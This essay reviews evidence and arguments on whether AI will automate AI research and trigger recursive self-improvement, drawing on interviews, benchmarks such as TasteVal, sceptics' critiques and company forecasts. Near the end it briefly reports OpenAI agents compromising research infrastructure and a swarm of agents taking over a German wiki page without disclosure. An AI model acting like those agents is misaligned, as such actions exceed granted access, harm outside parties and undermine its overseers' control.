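*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports that 21 participants clearly addressed whether existing trends would continue until AI could match human researchers, and 12 of them expected that they would. Sceptics usually thought AI still needed a breakthrough, for example in memory, in creativity, or in telling true hypotheses from false ones. Current company researchers mostly expected the trends to continue, former ones had mixed views, and academics were spread across the range. One professor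 saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

Sixteen of the 25 transcripts include some doubt about explosive growth. That count includes anyone who raised a technical doubt at any point, even if they still thought an explosion was possible. Only two people clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but the way participants were recruited probably kept that number low. Twelve people expected AI to match human researchers, and at least three of them also had doubts about an explosion. Those views are compatible, because full automation need not lead to an explosion.

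Twenty-two participants discussed milestones or evidence that would change their minds. Coding ability came up most often, in eight interviews, followed by demonstrations of autonomous research in five. One professor would have been impressed by 10,000 lines of code without an error. A nonprofit researcher wanted to see AI train a model with seven billion parameters with almost no help.

One company researcher planned on METR's time horizon doubling every four months and thought 40-hour tasks were about five doublings away, which meant spring 2027. The best models reportedly reached that length by November 2026, so even this insider's estimate was about half a year too late.

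Sceptics and believers also shared some near-term expectations. A PhD student who doubted that current language models could produce groundbreaking ideas still expected AI to find much more efficient ways of training models within a year or two. Evidence that AI had done so would therefore not settle the disagreement between the two groups. According to Field, the interviewees accepted that AI can improve AI development but disagreed about whether the improvements compound.

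### Why company and university researchers disagree

Participants offered several explanations for the split. Of these, direct access to unreleased systems is the most likely to make company researchers better informed. A former company researcher said insiders had "first-person experience of how fast things have gone" and had seen earlier objections turn out to be false.

This advantage has limits. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* points out that employees see private information only from their own company, and not all of that, because companies keep some projects separate. An employee who has used an unreleased model knows something about what the public will see months later, but has no comparable knowledge of what happens after full automation, because no company has reached it. People who follow public releases can also see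 that many old objections were wrong.

The four former company researchers provide a weak test of this explanation. They had seen progress from the inside, yet their views were mixed, so direct experience does not seem to convince everyone. But their knowledge may have been out of date, and people with doubts may have been more likely to leave.

If believers in recursive self-improvement are more likely to join AI companies, company researchers would be more confident than academics even if both groups had seen the same evidence. Colleagues who already agree may then reassure one another. But researchers also move to companies for the pay. According to research from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, top 1% earnings in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million, in 2015 dollars, while top academic salaries rose from $301,000 to $392,000. Young researchers account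 for much of the growing movement into companies, and some of them may have had no firm view on self-improvement when they joined.

AI's long history of broken promises gives academics good reason to ask for evidence, but their scepticism may also have social causes. One professor described criticism as a cultural habit that makes people who don't criticise seem uninformed. Another participant said that anyone who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". If that risk keeps academics from examining the arguments, their scepticism partly reflects a lack of attention. A PhD student doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem at all.

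Funding gives researchers in both companies and universities a reason to distort what they say. Companies want to impress investors, while one company researcher said that academics feared losing funding if they discussed recursive self-improvement. Anonymous interviews reduce the pressure to exaggerate or keep quiet. They are less effective at correcting for sincere beliefs formed in workplaces where, as several participants reported, leaders encourage talk of recursive self-improvement.

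Company researchers have since made similar claims under their own names. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, covered by Fortune (2026), asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Field counts 1,224 signatures. This request is harder to explain as a sales pitch than a promise of rapid progress, although warning that a product is powerful can also advertise it. The signers wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. But in the text reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they also wrote that it is hard to predict how much this would accelerate progress, an uncertainty many sceptics share.

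### Choosing ideas and carrying them out

In 15 of the interviews, participants distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Some called the missing ability creativity or research taste. Two thought AI could already produce plenty of ideas and that the difficulty was telling which were good. The PhD student who doubted AI's capacity for groundbreaking ideas argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while AI models tend to learn what is typical. The student added that even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise the valuable ones. The experts' difficulty is a reason to expect slow progress, but it also lowers the standard AI must meet to match people.

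*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports interviews with eight people, four of whom had helped develop large language models. All eight expected automation over the following five years to be concentrated in coding and debugging. Six stressed that choosing what to investigate takes little time but matters a great deal to a project. AI could therefore take over the tasks that fill most of a researcher's hours while people still make the most important decisions.

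The researchers disagreed mainly about the pace of automation. Two expected that within five years AI would turn a plain-language description into a working experiment, four expected better assistants but little full automation, and two expected only modest help. The two most optimistic were closest, because by 2026 AI agents could turn such descriptions into at least small working experiments. The two who expected only modest help also doubted that research would speed up much even if AI could implement experiments and fix bugs. One of them thought researchers need to write unfamiliar code themselves to understand their results, an objection that applies even if AI gets better at coding.

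For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson asked five current or former company researchers in March 2024 to imagine a company that replaced each employee with 30 AI copies, which had the same skills but thought 30 times as fast. The company would have 900 times as much research labour, but its compute for experiments would keep growing at the usual rate.

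| Researcher | Effect on the pace of progress | Speed-up of experiments from better design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years of progress in 4 or 5 | 15% |
| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | Some, but less than from removing all bugs |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 2 to 4 times |
| 4 | 10 years in 3 or 4 | 2 to 5 times |
| 5 | 10 years in 1 or 2 | 10% to 15% |

Even the most optimistic of the researchers interviewed estimated that 900 times the labour would make progress only 20 times faster, mainly because experiments would still take time and compute. The researchers disagreed widely about how much choosing better experiments could help. One thought that competent researchers already choose experiments nearly as well as anyone could, while another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value and that AI might find more of those.

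The 38 interviews in the three studies are not independent opinions from a cross-section of the field. All three teams recruited partly through professional contacts, and because the participants are anonymous, readers can't rule out that the same person appears more than once. Leibowich and his co-authors say their own sample best represents researchers who expect fairly quick progress.

### Testing research taste

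By October 2026, researchers had directly tested part of the claim about ideas. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI models choose experiments and interpret the results once someone has set the problem. Its eight tasks include choosing training data and fine-tuning models. The model describes an experiment in words, and a separate AI agent, the same one in every run, writes the code, runs it on a single chip and reports the results. The model then decides what to try next. Each run ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours overall.

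Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who used the same coding agent under the same limits but could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. The best human attempt at each task became the standard. A model that needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a score that took the expert 40 has a compute multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about $282 a run, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The comparison favours the humans in one way, because it uses their best attempt but an average of the model's runs.

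The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the models' final results has doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no significant acceleration. A small lead in quality can save a lot of time. For example, if every doubling of chip time adds five points to a run's score, a researcher who stays five points ahead reaches any given score in half the time, a multiplier of 2, but finishes only five points higher. The trend in the multiplier matters more if companies are short of compute for experiments, and the trend in quality matters more if progress depends on results that nobody has yet reached.

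These results count against the view that AI would automate only the implementation of experiments before 2029. On small, well-defined problems, AI already chooses experiments at least as well as the experts Jaffe and Sherburn recruited. But each problem came with a quick and reliable score, which frontier research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant, and the experts never attempted the harder version, so they might have done worse too. In the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn's team reviewed, models were also worse than experts at judging whether an improvement was real. In the strongest human runs, the experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for such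 variation.

The test provides little evidence about how well models can invent methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 model submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so the tasks cannot show whether people are better at inventing methods.

TasteVal does not test how well AI chooses research problems, and AI does worse on skills related to that choice. In August 2026 Anthropic published a test in which models chose between pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% by chance. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but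 fell well short on specific approaches. Both tests reward agreement with people, so an AI would score lower if its ideas were better than the ones researchers preferred.

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar gap in political economy. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. A leading scholar is a high standard, so the models could still choose better questions than most researchers do.

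Faster progress in research taste would bring some forecasts forward. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate into the AI Futures Model, using Kokotajlo's inputs from August 2026, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that AI improves as quickly at choosing problems as at choosing experiments, and that a trend on single-chip tasks also holds for frontier research. The weaker results on selecting ideas give some reason to doubt the first assumption.

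They also added taste to Cunningham and colleagues' test of whether the loop sustains itself. With research fully automated, the loop sustained itself across most of the plausible range. But if a third of research spending still went to human researchers, the loop could not sustain itself once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Companies probably exceed that share already, given how much they spend on compute for experiments. On this calculation, better taste would do much more to make acceleration self-sustaining after companies stopped paying human researchers than before.

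## A sceptic's forecast: diminishing returns

Jaffe and Sherburn's calculation allowed for a self-sustaining loop, but Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, thinks today's loop is far too weak. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), he estimated from current data that it would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects AI to advance very quickly compared with almost any other technology, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it and that he could be doing the same. But he doubts there will be a sudden explosion "anytime soon". Because that phrase sets no end date, his forecast is harder to score than Clark's.

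### Naam's premises

His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI is already superhuman at some narrow tasks and already helps to improve AI.
2. Real AI research is much harder than benchmarks suggest.
3. Huge increases in AI activity produce small increases in useful work.
4. AI progress shows no sign of acceleration.
5. Keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and companies may need better AI just to maintain it.
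6. Ideas get harder to find, whoever is looking for them.
7. The feedback from better AI to better research is therefore too weak to sustain itself.

There is good evidence that AI finds real research harder than benchmarks. Naam compared measured progress with the AI 2027 scenario and with time horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index. He found that OpenAI's models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than coding benchmarks had led him to expect. But such a gap may only delay recursive self-improvement. If AI's time horizon on real research were a tenth of its horizon on METR's tasks, and both doubled every 3.6 months, the research horizon would be about a year behind. The gap would matter far more if the research horizon were also growing more slowly.

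Naam bases the claim about activity and useful work on OpenAI's figures. The number of tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) used per researcher at the company rose 124-fold, but the number of experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. A 124-fold increase is almost seven doublings, so each doubling of AI use went with about 7% more experiments.

That is a very poor return if the number of experiments is a fair measure of research, but it may not be. A company with limited chips cannot run 124 times as many experiments, however much help its researchers get. The extra tokens might have gone into choosing better experiments or finding bugs before a run, which a count of experiments would not reflect. This possibility weakens the inference that AI adds little, but it hardly helps the case for an explosion, since it implies that compute limits what researchers can do.

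The premise about resources is true, but it supports the sceptic's forecast less than it seems to, because a loop would itself supply one of these resources, research labour, in exponentially growing amounts. Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 1 for the return to research is also close to the threshold for a fully automated loop, not several times below it. The loop would not supply chips in the same way, so the premise supports the forecast more strongly if experiments need a lot of compute.

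Anthropic's report that more powerful AI has been key to maintaining the pace also only partly supports Naam. The pace could be steady because two large effects happen to cancel out: the problems are getting harder, and AI is getting better at helping to solve them. A modest change in either could visibly speed up or slow down progress.

### The same progress on different scales

Whether progress is accelerating depends partly on how one plots it. Suppose the longest task an AI system can do starts at one hour and grows for four years, while the company triples its research spending each year:

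| Year | Task length at year's end | Hours gained | Doublings gained | Spending that year | Cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 hours | 2 | 1.58 | $1 billion | $0.6 billion |
| 2 | 8 hours | 5 | 1.42 | $3 billion | $2.1 billion |
| 3 | 20 hours | 12 | 1.32 | $9 billion | $6.8 billion |
| 4 | 45 hours | 25 | 1.17 | $27 billion | $23 billion |

This invented series curves upwards on a graph with hours on the vertical axis. It flattens out on a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same height, and it shows steeply diminishing returns when plotted against spending. Someone could honestly use it to argue for or against acceleration.

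Smith (2026) reports in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found a similar pattern in real data. AI progress has accelerated over time, but each unit of progress has cost more than the last. For forecasting what AI will be able to do in 2028, the trend over time matters most, as long as investors keep paying. The rising cost matters more for forecasting self-sustaining acceleration, which cannot rely on a growing budget.

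Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy published an older argument of the same kind, based on chess. If a machine's rate of improvement is proportional only to the logarithm of its intelligence, its intelligence grows only slightly faster than linearly, so Good was wrong to say that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. But chess strength is usually measured by a rating, and every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, ignoring draws. A program that gains 100 points a year improves linearly by its rating, while its odds of beating its original version grow by about 78% a year. Nobody knows whether the rating or the odds is the better model for intelligence.

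This objection applies to Naam's claim that progress shows no acceleration, but it applies less to an estimate of the whole loop's strength. If the points on a capability index were half as large, a given gain in efficiency would add twice as many points, and each point would raise researchers' productivity by half as much, so the change of units cancels out. A critic who rejects the figure of five to ten therefore has to dispute the measurements behind it.

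### Data from a time when people did the research

One could dispute them because they describe a period when people did most of the work. By Kwa's formula, in which human time is the only limit, raising AI's share of the work from 20% to 30% makes research about 14% faster, while raising it from 80% to 90% makes research twice as fast. A loop measured early would therefore look much weaker than the same loop near full automation.

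Naam (2026) replied to the general point in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, arguing that diminishing returns do not disappear when AI does all the research and coding. Naam is right about how hard ideas are to find, since that depends little on who is looking. But this doesn't answer the arithmetic above, which concerns how much research effort an improvement in AI adds. Limited compute for experiments would be a better objection, because it would reduce the gain from automating the last human tasks.

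Tom Davidson of Forethought reads the historical evidence more favourably. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports his March 2025 estimate that the loop would most likely compress three years of AI progress into one, and possibly as many as ten. It adds that past returns to algorithmic research may be below the threshold but have a good chance of exceeding it. *Rebooting the Singularity*, which Davidson co-wrote, answers several sceptics with philosophical and empirical arguments and concludes that people should take rapid AI-driven progress more seriously.

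Davidson's evidence also comes mostly from human research, so the objection applies to him as well as to Naam. Their forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because a sudden increase in research labour can bring a burst of progress even when the loop is weak. Davidson could therefore be right about the year even if Naam is right about the loop.

Measurements from autumn 2026 allow a rough check on Naam's factor. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put progress at about twice the earlier pace and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On those figures, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the earlier one. For feedback to raise 1.2 to 2, each 1% of progress has to lead to a further 0.4%, then 0.16%, and so on, because 1.2 / (1 − 0.4) = 2. To sustain itself, the loop would have to be 2.5 times as strong,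 with each 1% leading to a further 1%.

At the low end of METR's range, a pace 1.3 times the old one, the same calculation gives a factor of about 5.4, which is within Naam's range. So the central estimate counts against his number, but the uncertainty does not rule it out. The calculation also assumes that the pace has settled at its new level. If the pace is still rising, the loop is stronger than the calculation suggests, and the method could not detect a loop that was already self-sustaining.

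The assessment is stronger evidence against Naam's premise, published less than six weeks earlier, that progress shows no sign of acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR as also seeing no strong diminishing returns that would stop a further speed-up. Outsiders cannot check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A doubling at one company is also far short of the runaway growth that Naam was arguing against.

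### Whether more agents help

In the usual growth equation, better software provides more automated researchers, so the result depends heavily on how much extra researchers add. In his October follow-up, Naam argued that running many AI agents in parallel solves problems faster but does much less to solve harder ones. In the experiments he collected, gains on harder problems shrank quickly as agents were added and sometimes seemed to stop. To compare these experiments with the models that predict an explosion, he scaled each curve so that its gain from one agent to ten equalled one unit, then extended the curves to a billion agents. At that point, the models' curves were orders of magnitude above those extrapolated from the experiments.

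Much of that gap comes from extending the curves so far. Suppose ability rises by one unit whenever the number of agents grows tenfold. Compared with one agent, a hundred then add two units and a billion add nine. If ability instead rises with the square root of the number of agents, and ten agents still add one unit, a hundred add about four and a billion about 14,600. Both curves have diminishing returns, and it might be hard to tell them apart in small experiments.

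The comparison also mixes research speed with problem difficulty. The growth equation describes how much faster research goes with more researchers, and Naam agrees that agents add speed, but his curves show how hard a problem agents can solve. If AI research is mostly the routine cycle of enlarging, breaking and fixing systems that Clark describes, the loop depends on speed. If it depends on rare conceptual breakthroughs, Naam's measure is the relevant one, and his objection resembles Tadepalli's complaint that no number of beginners can replace one exceptional researcher.

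Naam says he will recalibrate as evidence comes in, and a breakthrough in how well agents divide up a hard problem would clearly count against his forecast. Such a breakthrough may already have happened. The introduction to Naam's follow-up mentions that OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, is widely attributed to a large swarm of agents. However, we cannot tell from this one solution how far a single agent running the same model would have got.

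### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring machine intelligence, objected to an earlier step in the argument. In a 2017 essay he argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain, and that most of what people can do comes from tools and knowledge that earlier generations left behind. On this view, a better brain in the same surroundings would soon be limited by them.

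He also treated science as an existing self-improving system. Science produces tools that speed up science, but he judged that its progress has been roughly linear even though the number of scientists has grown enormously. Researchers have to learn more before they can contribute, find it harder to coordinate, and work on harder problems. This is Naam's argument on a larger scale, and it has the same weakness, which is that there is no agreed unit for the importance of a discovery. Progress was exponential for decades if it is measured by, for example, the number of transistors on a chip.

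An AI's dependence on its surroundings is a good objection to the idea that a lone machine could become omniscient by rewriting its own code. It is a weaker objection to recursive self-improvement at an AI company, where very large numbers of automated researchers would have chips, training data and the existing literature. They would still depend on the outside world for new chips and for experiments in fields such as biology.

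Chollet added that no human or other known intelligence "has ever designed anything smarter than itself". The blog post *Morning Coffee* calls this circular because it assumes that what has not happened yet cannot happen, and argues that Claude Opus already surpasses its designers by many measures. Chollet could reply that thousands of people and a civilisation produced Claude. An AI system that designed a clearly better successor without people would be direct evidence against his claim, but nobody has reported one. Faster progress at Anthropic is weaker evidence, because people there still choose the research directions. If one accepts Anthropic's capability index as the scale, however, that faster progress does count against his expectation that friction will keep progress roughly linear.

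### What the "self" is

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. To improve anything, a system needs a signal that distinguishes better results from worse ones. Companies can automate that signal in programming and mathematics, which Salvaggio thinks explains much of the recent progress. He argues that a model cannot yet produce equally good signals for every part of its own development, so something outside it has to supply them and change them when they stop working.

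He compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. Copies of one model share the same training, so they tend to converge on the same ideas, and more rounds may only amplify what they already share. His main evidence is an experiment from summer 2026 in which researchers gave AI agents the questions from unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference. The agents had to design a study, carry it out and evaluate the results, and the papers' human authors graded their work. The agents managed the engineering but failed badly at the rest. They didn't use feedback well or start again when an approach had clearly failed.

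The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes nearly the opposite view. According to Smith, Patel thinks AI research resembles the mathematics that AI has suddenly become so good at, because researchers can check results and give models thousands of rounds of practice. TasteVal supports part of each view, since models did well when they could see a score and apparently much worse when they couldn't.

Salvaggio's question is most damaging to the idea of a sealed system that improves itself by reflection, but recursive self-improvement as a forecaster would define it does not require such a system. An automated researcher that trains a small model and measures the result gets a signal from outside itself, and a company can also learn from customers, new data and rival products. The objection applies more to full automation, when AI would have to decide which signals were worth pursuing.

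To overturn the sceptic's objection, agents would have to pick a worthwhile question, work out what evidence would settle it, and abandon a failed approach without a person telling them to. The models failed to design useful evaluations for METR, so his objection largely stands. But the faster progress at Anthropic suggests that AI can speed up research considerably before it meets this standard.

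### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor start from technology's effects on society. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argued that AI is comparable to transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet, not to a separate superintelligent species. In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) added that this framework holds unless some discontinuity occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement. But he also argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

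In September, after Anthropic published its chart of how much research AI completes, Narayanan set out the steps people tend to skip. A person can delegate a task to AI without automating it, a company can automate tasks without automating the process that connects them, and even an automated process may not bring faster progress. Faster progress need not lead to recursive self-improvement or an explosion. He cites the precedent of software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers and release software only moderately faster.

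He expects the same in AI research. People can hand AI the work they understand well enough to specify, but they will still have to do the work between those tasks that is hard to put into words. He predicts no sudden jump even if AI did all of the specified tasks. His own group has found that agents lack creativity and judgment in open-ended research, but he gives this little weight because agents might soon improve. The next generation of models is therefore less likely to weaken his argument than Salvaggio's.

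This prediction is unusually easy to test. In August 2026, AI completed about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision, and none with full autonomy. If the share approaches 100% and the pace of progress then jumps, Narayanan will have been wrong. The autumn figures show no such jump, but they do show a larger effect than his software precedent would suggest. METR attributes most of a doubling in pace to AI, even though most of the work still needs closer human involvement.

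Narayanan could reply that the index does not measure real progress. He points to a "production-progress paradox" in science, in which individual researchers become more productive while their field slows down, partly because researchers pursue similar ideas. AI could make this worse if everyone consults the same few models. But he also thinks that true progress becomes clear only in retrospect, so critics might have to wait years for evidence he would accept on this point.

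People may also choose to keep some of the human bottleneck. Narayanan considers it essential for keeping control of AI and wants regulators to focus on fully closed research loops. He welcomed a statement from OpenAI that companies should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until they can do so safely. If companies or governments act on these views, full automation could come later than estimates of AI's abilities imply, even if the sceptics are wrong about diminishing returns.

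## Company forecasts and the money behind them

Naam and most of the other sceptics argue from public data. Executives at AI companies can also see unreleased models and internal figures, so they are better informed than almost anyone else who makes these forecasts. But they also have more reason to exaggerate, because their companies can raise money more easily if investors expect self-improving AI soon.

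### What the companies have forecast

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set two targets in an October 2025 livestream, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. Clark's essay followed in May 2026, and in June he and Marina Favaro wrote *When AI builds itself* for Anthropic. On September 6, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave an update on Altman's targets.

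| Speaker and date | Exact words | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, October 2025 | "by September of next year, we have an intern-level AI research assistant" | September 2026 |
| Altman, October 2025 | "by March 2028, we have a legitimate AI researcher" | March 2028 |
| Clark, May 2026 | "a likely chance (60%+)" that AI research with no human involvement "happens by the end of 2028" | End of 2028 |
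| Favaro and Clark, June 2026 | "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for" | None |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | "strong progress toward creating an automated AI researcher by March of 2028" | March 2028 |

Only some of these forecasts are about full automation. OpenAI now says the AI researcher it wants by March 2028 would work under human supervision, so the company could reach its target even if Clark's forecast failed. In 2025 the news report *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028* described the same target as a fully automated researcher, which would be much harder to build. Altman called both dates only "plausible", so missing one would hardly prove him wrong.

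Anthropic's June article is more cautious than the essay Clark had published a month earlier. Favaro and Clark think it unlikely that the trend will stall. They think it more likely that AI will do most of the development while people still set directions and judge results. They call full automation "plausible" but give no date for it. In May, Clark had told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that it was more likely than not by the end of 2028. The two positions are compatible, because people could set directions for a year or two and then stop, but the article does not mention Clark's forecast.

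Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the essay *An Alien Mind* (2026) on the same day as the company's update. He expects recursive self-improvement within a few years on the basis of internal results, according to a summary in Mowshowitz's commentary of the same name (2026). The essay is mainly a warning. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI 'An Alien Mind'* (The AI Downside, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.

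### The evidence for Clark's 60%

Clark, in *Import AI 455*, the newsletter issue that contains his essay, relies mostly on published test results:

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-Bench) | About 2%, late 2023 | 93.9%, spring 2026 |
| Reproducing the results of research papers (CORE-Bench) | 21.5%, September 2024 | 95.5%, December 2025 |
| Machine-learning competitions (MLE-Bench) | 16.9%, October 2024 | 64.4%, February 2026 |
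| Speeding up a small training program | 2.9 times as fast, May 2025 | 52 times as fast, April 2026 |

A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the training program four times as fast. Clark adds that AI systems can now manage other AI systems, so one agent can divide a large project among several others.

Clark also reports weaker results. In April 2026, the best AI systems scored 25–28% when they fine-tuned small models to do better on benchmarks, compared with 51% for the versions that researchers at AI companies had produced. Mathematicians used a Gemini model on about 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős and got 13 solutions, only one of which they thought was interesting. AI has since become much better at mathematics, but Clark acknowledges that mathematics and computer science may be unusually well suited to AI, so success there may not carry over to other fields.

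Readers can check these results for themselves, so their accuracy doesn't depend on Clark's position at Anthropic. His position matters more for which results he chose and how he got from them to 60%. Nearly all of the tests are scored automatically. Clark thinks AI may already be able to do all of AI engineering, but he says it is unclear how much of the research AI can do. His 60% is a judgment about the research, so someone could accept every number in the table and still reasonably estimate 30%.

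### Whether OpenAI met its 2026 target

In September OpenAI announced that it had reached the research-intern goal "according to our measurements". It defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, taken the measurements and judged the result itself. Altman's 2025 phrase, "intern-level", gave outsiders no threshold to check, so the company had a lot of freedom to decide what would count.

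Much of OpenAI's evidence shows how heavily its researchers use AI agents, which they could do even if the agents were mediocre. Its figures on success are more relevant. Agents generally succeeded at more of their tasks in July than in January, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. That still fits the definition, since human interns need correction too. METR's finding in November that recent models can finish tasks about a working week long also fits it.

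OpenAI therefore probably met its target as it defined it. The target was modest, because the agents still did very little high-level planning and people still set the research priorities. Another weakness, which the March 2028 target shares, is that OpenAI decides for itself whether it has succeeded.

### The sums at stake

When Favaro and Clark's article came out in June, Anthropic was worth almost $1 trillion and was preparing to go public, as Fortune (2026) noted. By November it was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to Salvaggio, and planned to begin trading on November 19. If the prospect of self-improving AI added 5% to that valuation, it would be worth $70 billion to shareholders.

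Altman announced OpenAI's targets in October 2025, on the day the company finished converting to a public benefit corporation. The conversion freed it from limits tied to its nonprofit charter and made it easier to raise capital. Investors considering OpenAI that week would have heard about both the targets and the new structure, though the two may have been unrelated.

Some start-ups depend on the idea even more directly. Clark mentions Recursive Superintelligence, which had just raised $500 million to automate AI research, and Mirendil, which has a similar goal. If full automation took another twenty years, Anthropic and OpenAI could still sell coding tools and chatbots, but a company that raised its money to automate research would have much more trouble explaining the delay to its investors.

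### The argument that the forecasts are hype

The argument from incentives goes roughly like this:

1. AI companies can raise more money, at higher valuations, if investors expect self-improving AI soon.
2. The people who make the forecasts share in the gains.
3. A wrong forecast costs them little, because the deadline falls long after the money arrives.
4. They would therefore make such forecasts whatever the evidence showed.
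5. Their forecasts are therefore no reason to expect self-improving AI soon.

The claims about money are mostly right. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he presumably gains when its value rises, and his deadline falls more than two years after the planned start of trading. His forecast carries some legal risk, because US investors can sue a company over misleading statements when it sells shares. But it would be hard to prove that an executive's opinion about 2028 was misleading.

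Having a motive to make a forecast doesn't mean a company would have made it "whatever the evidence showed". People often have a financial reason to say things they also believe, especially if those beliefs led them to found or join the company. Even if companies would have made these forecasts regardless of the evidence, the forecasts would only be uninformative and could still be right.

Events in 2026 do not fit well with the idea that executives simply said whatever raised the most money. If they had, they would have had little reason to ask for their own industry to slow down, and they would have given the public higher figures than they used in private.

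### Calls to slow down

In September, two months before the planned offering, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, an unusual request from a company about to sell shares. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), his first concern was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that several other AI leaders joined the call.

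A common reply is that such warnings also advertise the product, because a call to slow down implies that it is powerful. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, noted that Pachocki's call came on the same day as OpenAI's figures on how much work its agents do. Anthropic's planned valuation also suggests that its warnings did not deter investors, although the company's ordinary business could account for the whole increase since June. A warning can also help repair a company's reputation. In the week of Pachocki's essay, Fortune reported evidence that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had failed to disclose it.

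One way to judge these calls is by how much the people who make them give up. Anthropic's June article supports having "the option to slow or temporarily pause", though it is often described as a call for a pause. The company expects it would use this option if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Nobody has built a system that could verify such a pause, so Anthropic has not had to give anything up so far.

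Security concerns did slow some of OpenAI's work. After its agents compromised its research infrastructure in July, the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August it restricted its Astra model further because of signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by another 59%. But OpenAI's researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop, so the restrictions delayed work on one model but hardly changed the company's total use of chips for this kind of training.

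Warnings can also lead to regulation that companies cannot control. Anthropic planned to discuss recursive self-improvement with lawmakers, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), and OpenAI wants the law to require companies to publicly track their progress towards it. In China, Huxiu's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (roughly, "We can't let Silicon Valley's talk of AI brakes scare us", 2026) argues that these companies would gain from regulation. It claims that mandatory standards, outside audits and international coordination would entrench the leaders' position in law, because a follower that slows down never catches up.

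This objection is stronger for some rules than for others. Large companies could easily meet a requirement to publish progress figures, while a small rival might find it burdensome. A binding limit on training would hurt the leaders most, because they have the largest training runs. The Huxiu essay also cites a Gallup poll in which about seven in ten Americans opposed data centres in their area, and says that such opposition has led to several projects being cancelled. If fear of AI is part of the reason, companies that use warnings as advertising are making it harder to build the data centres they need.

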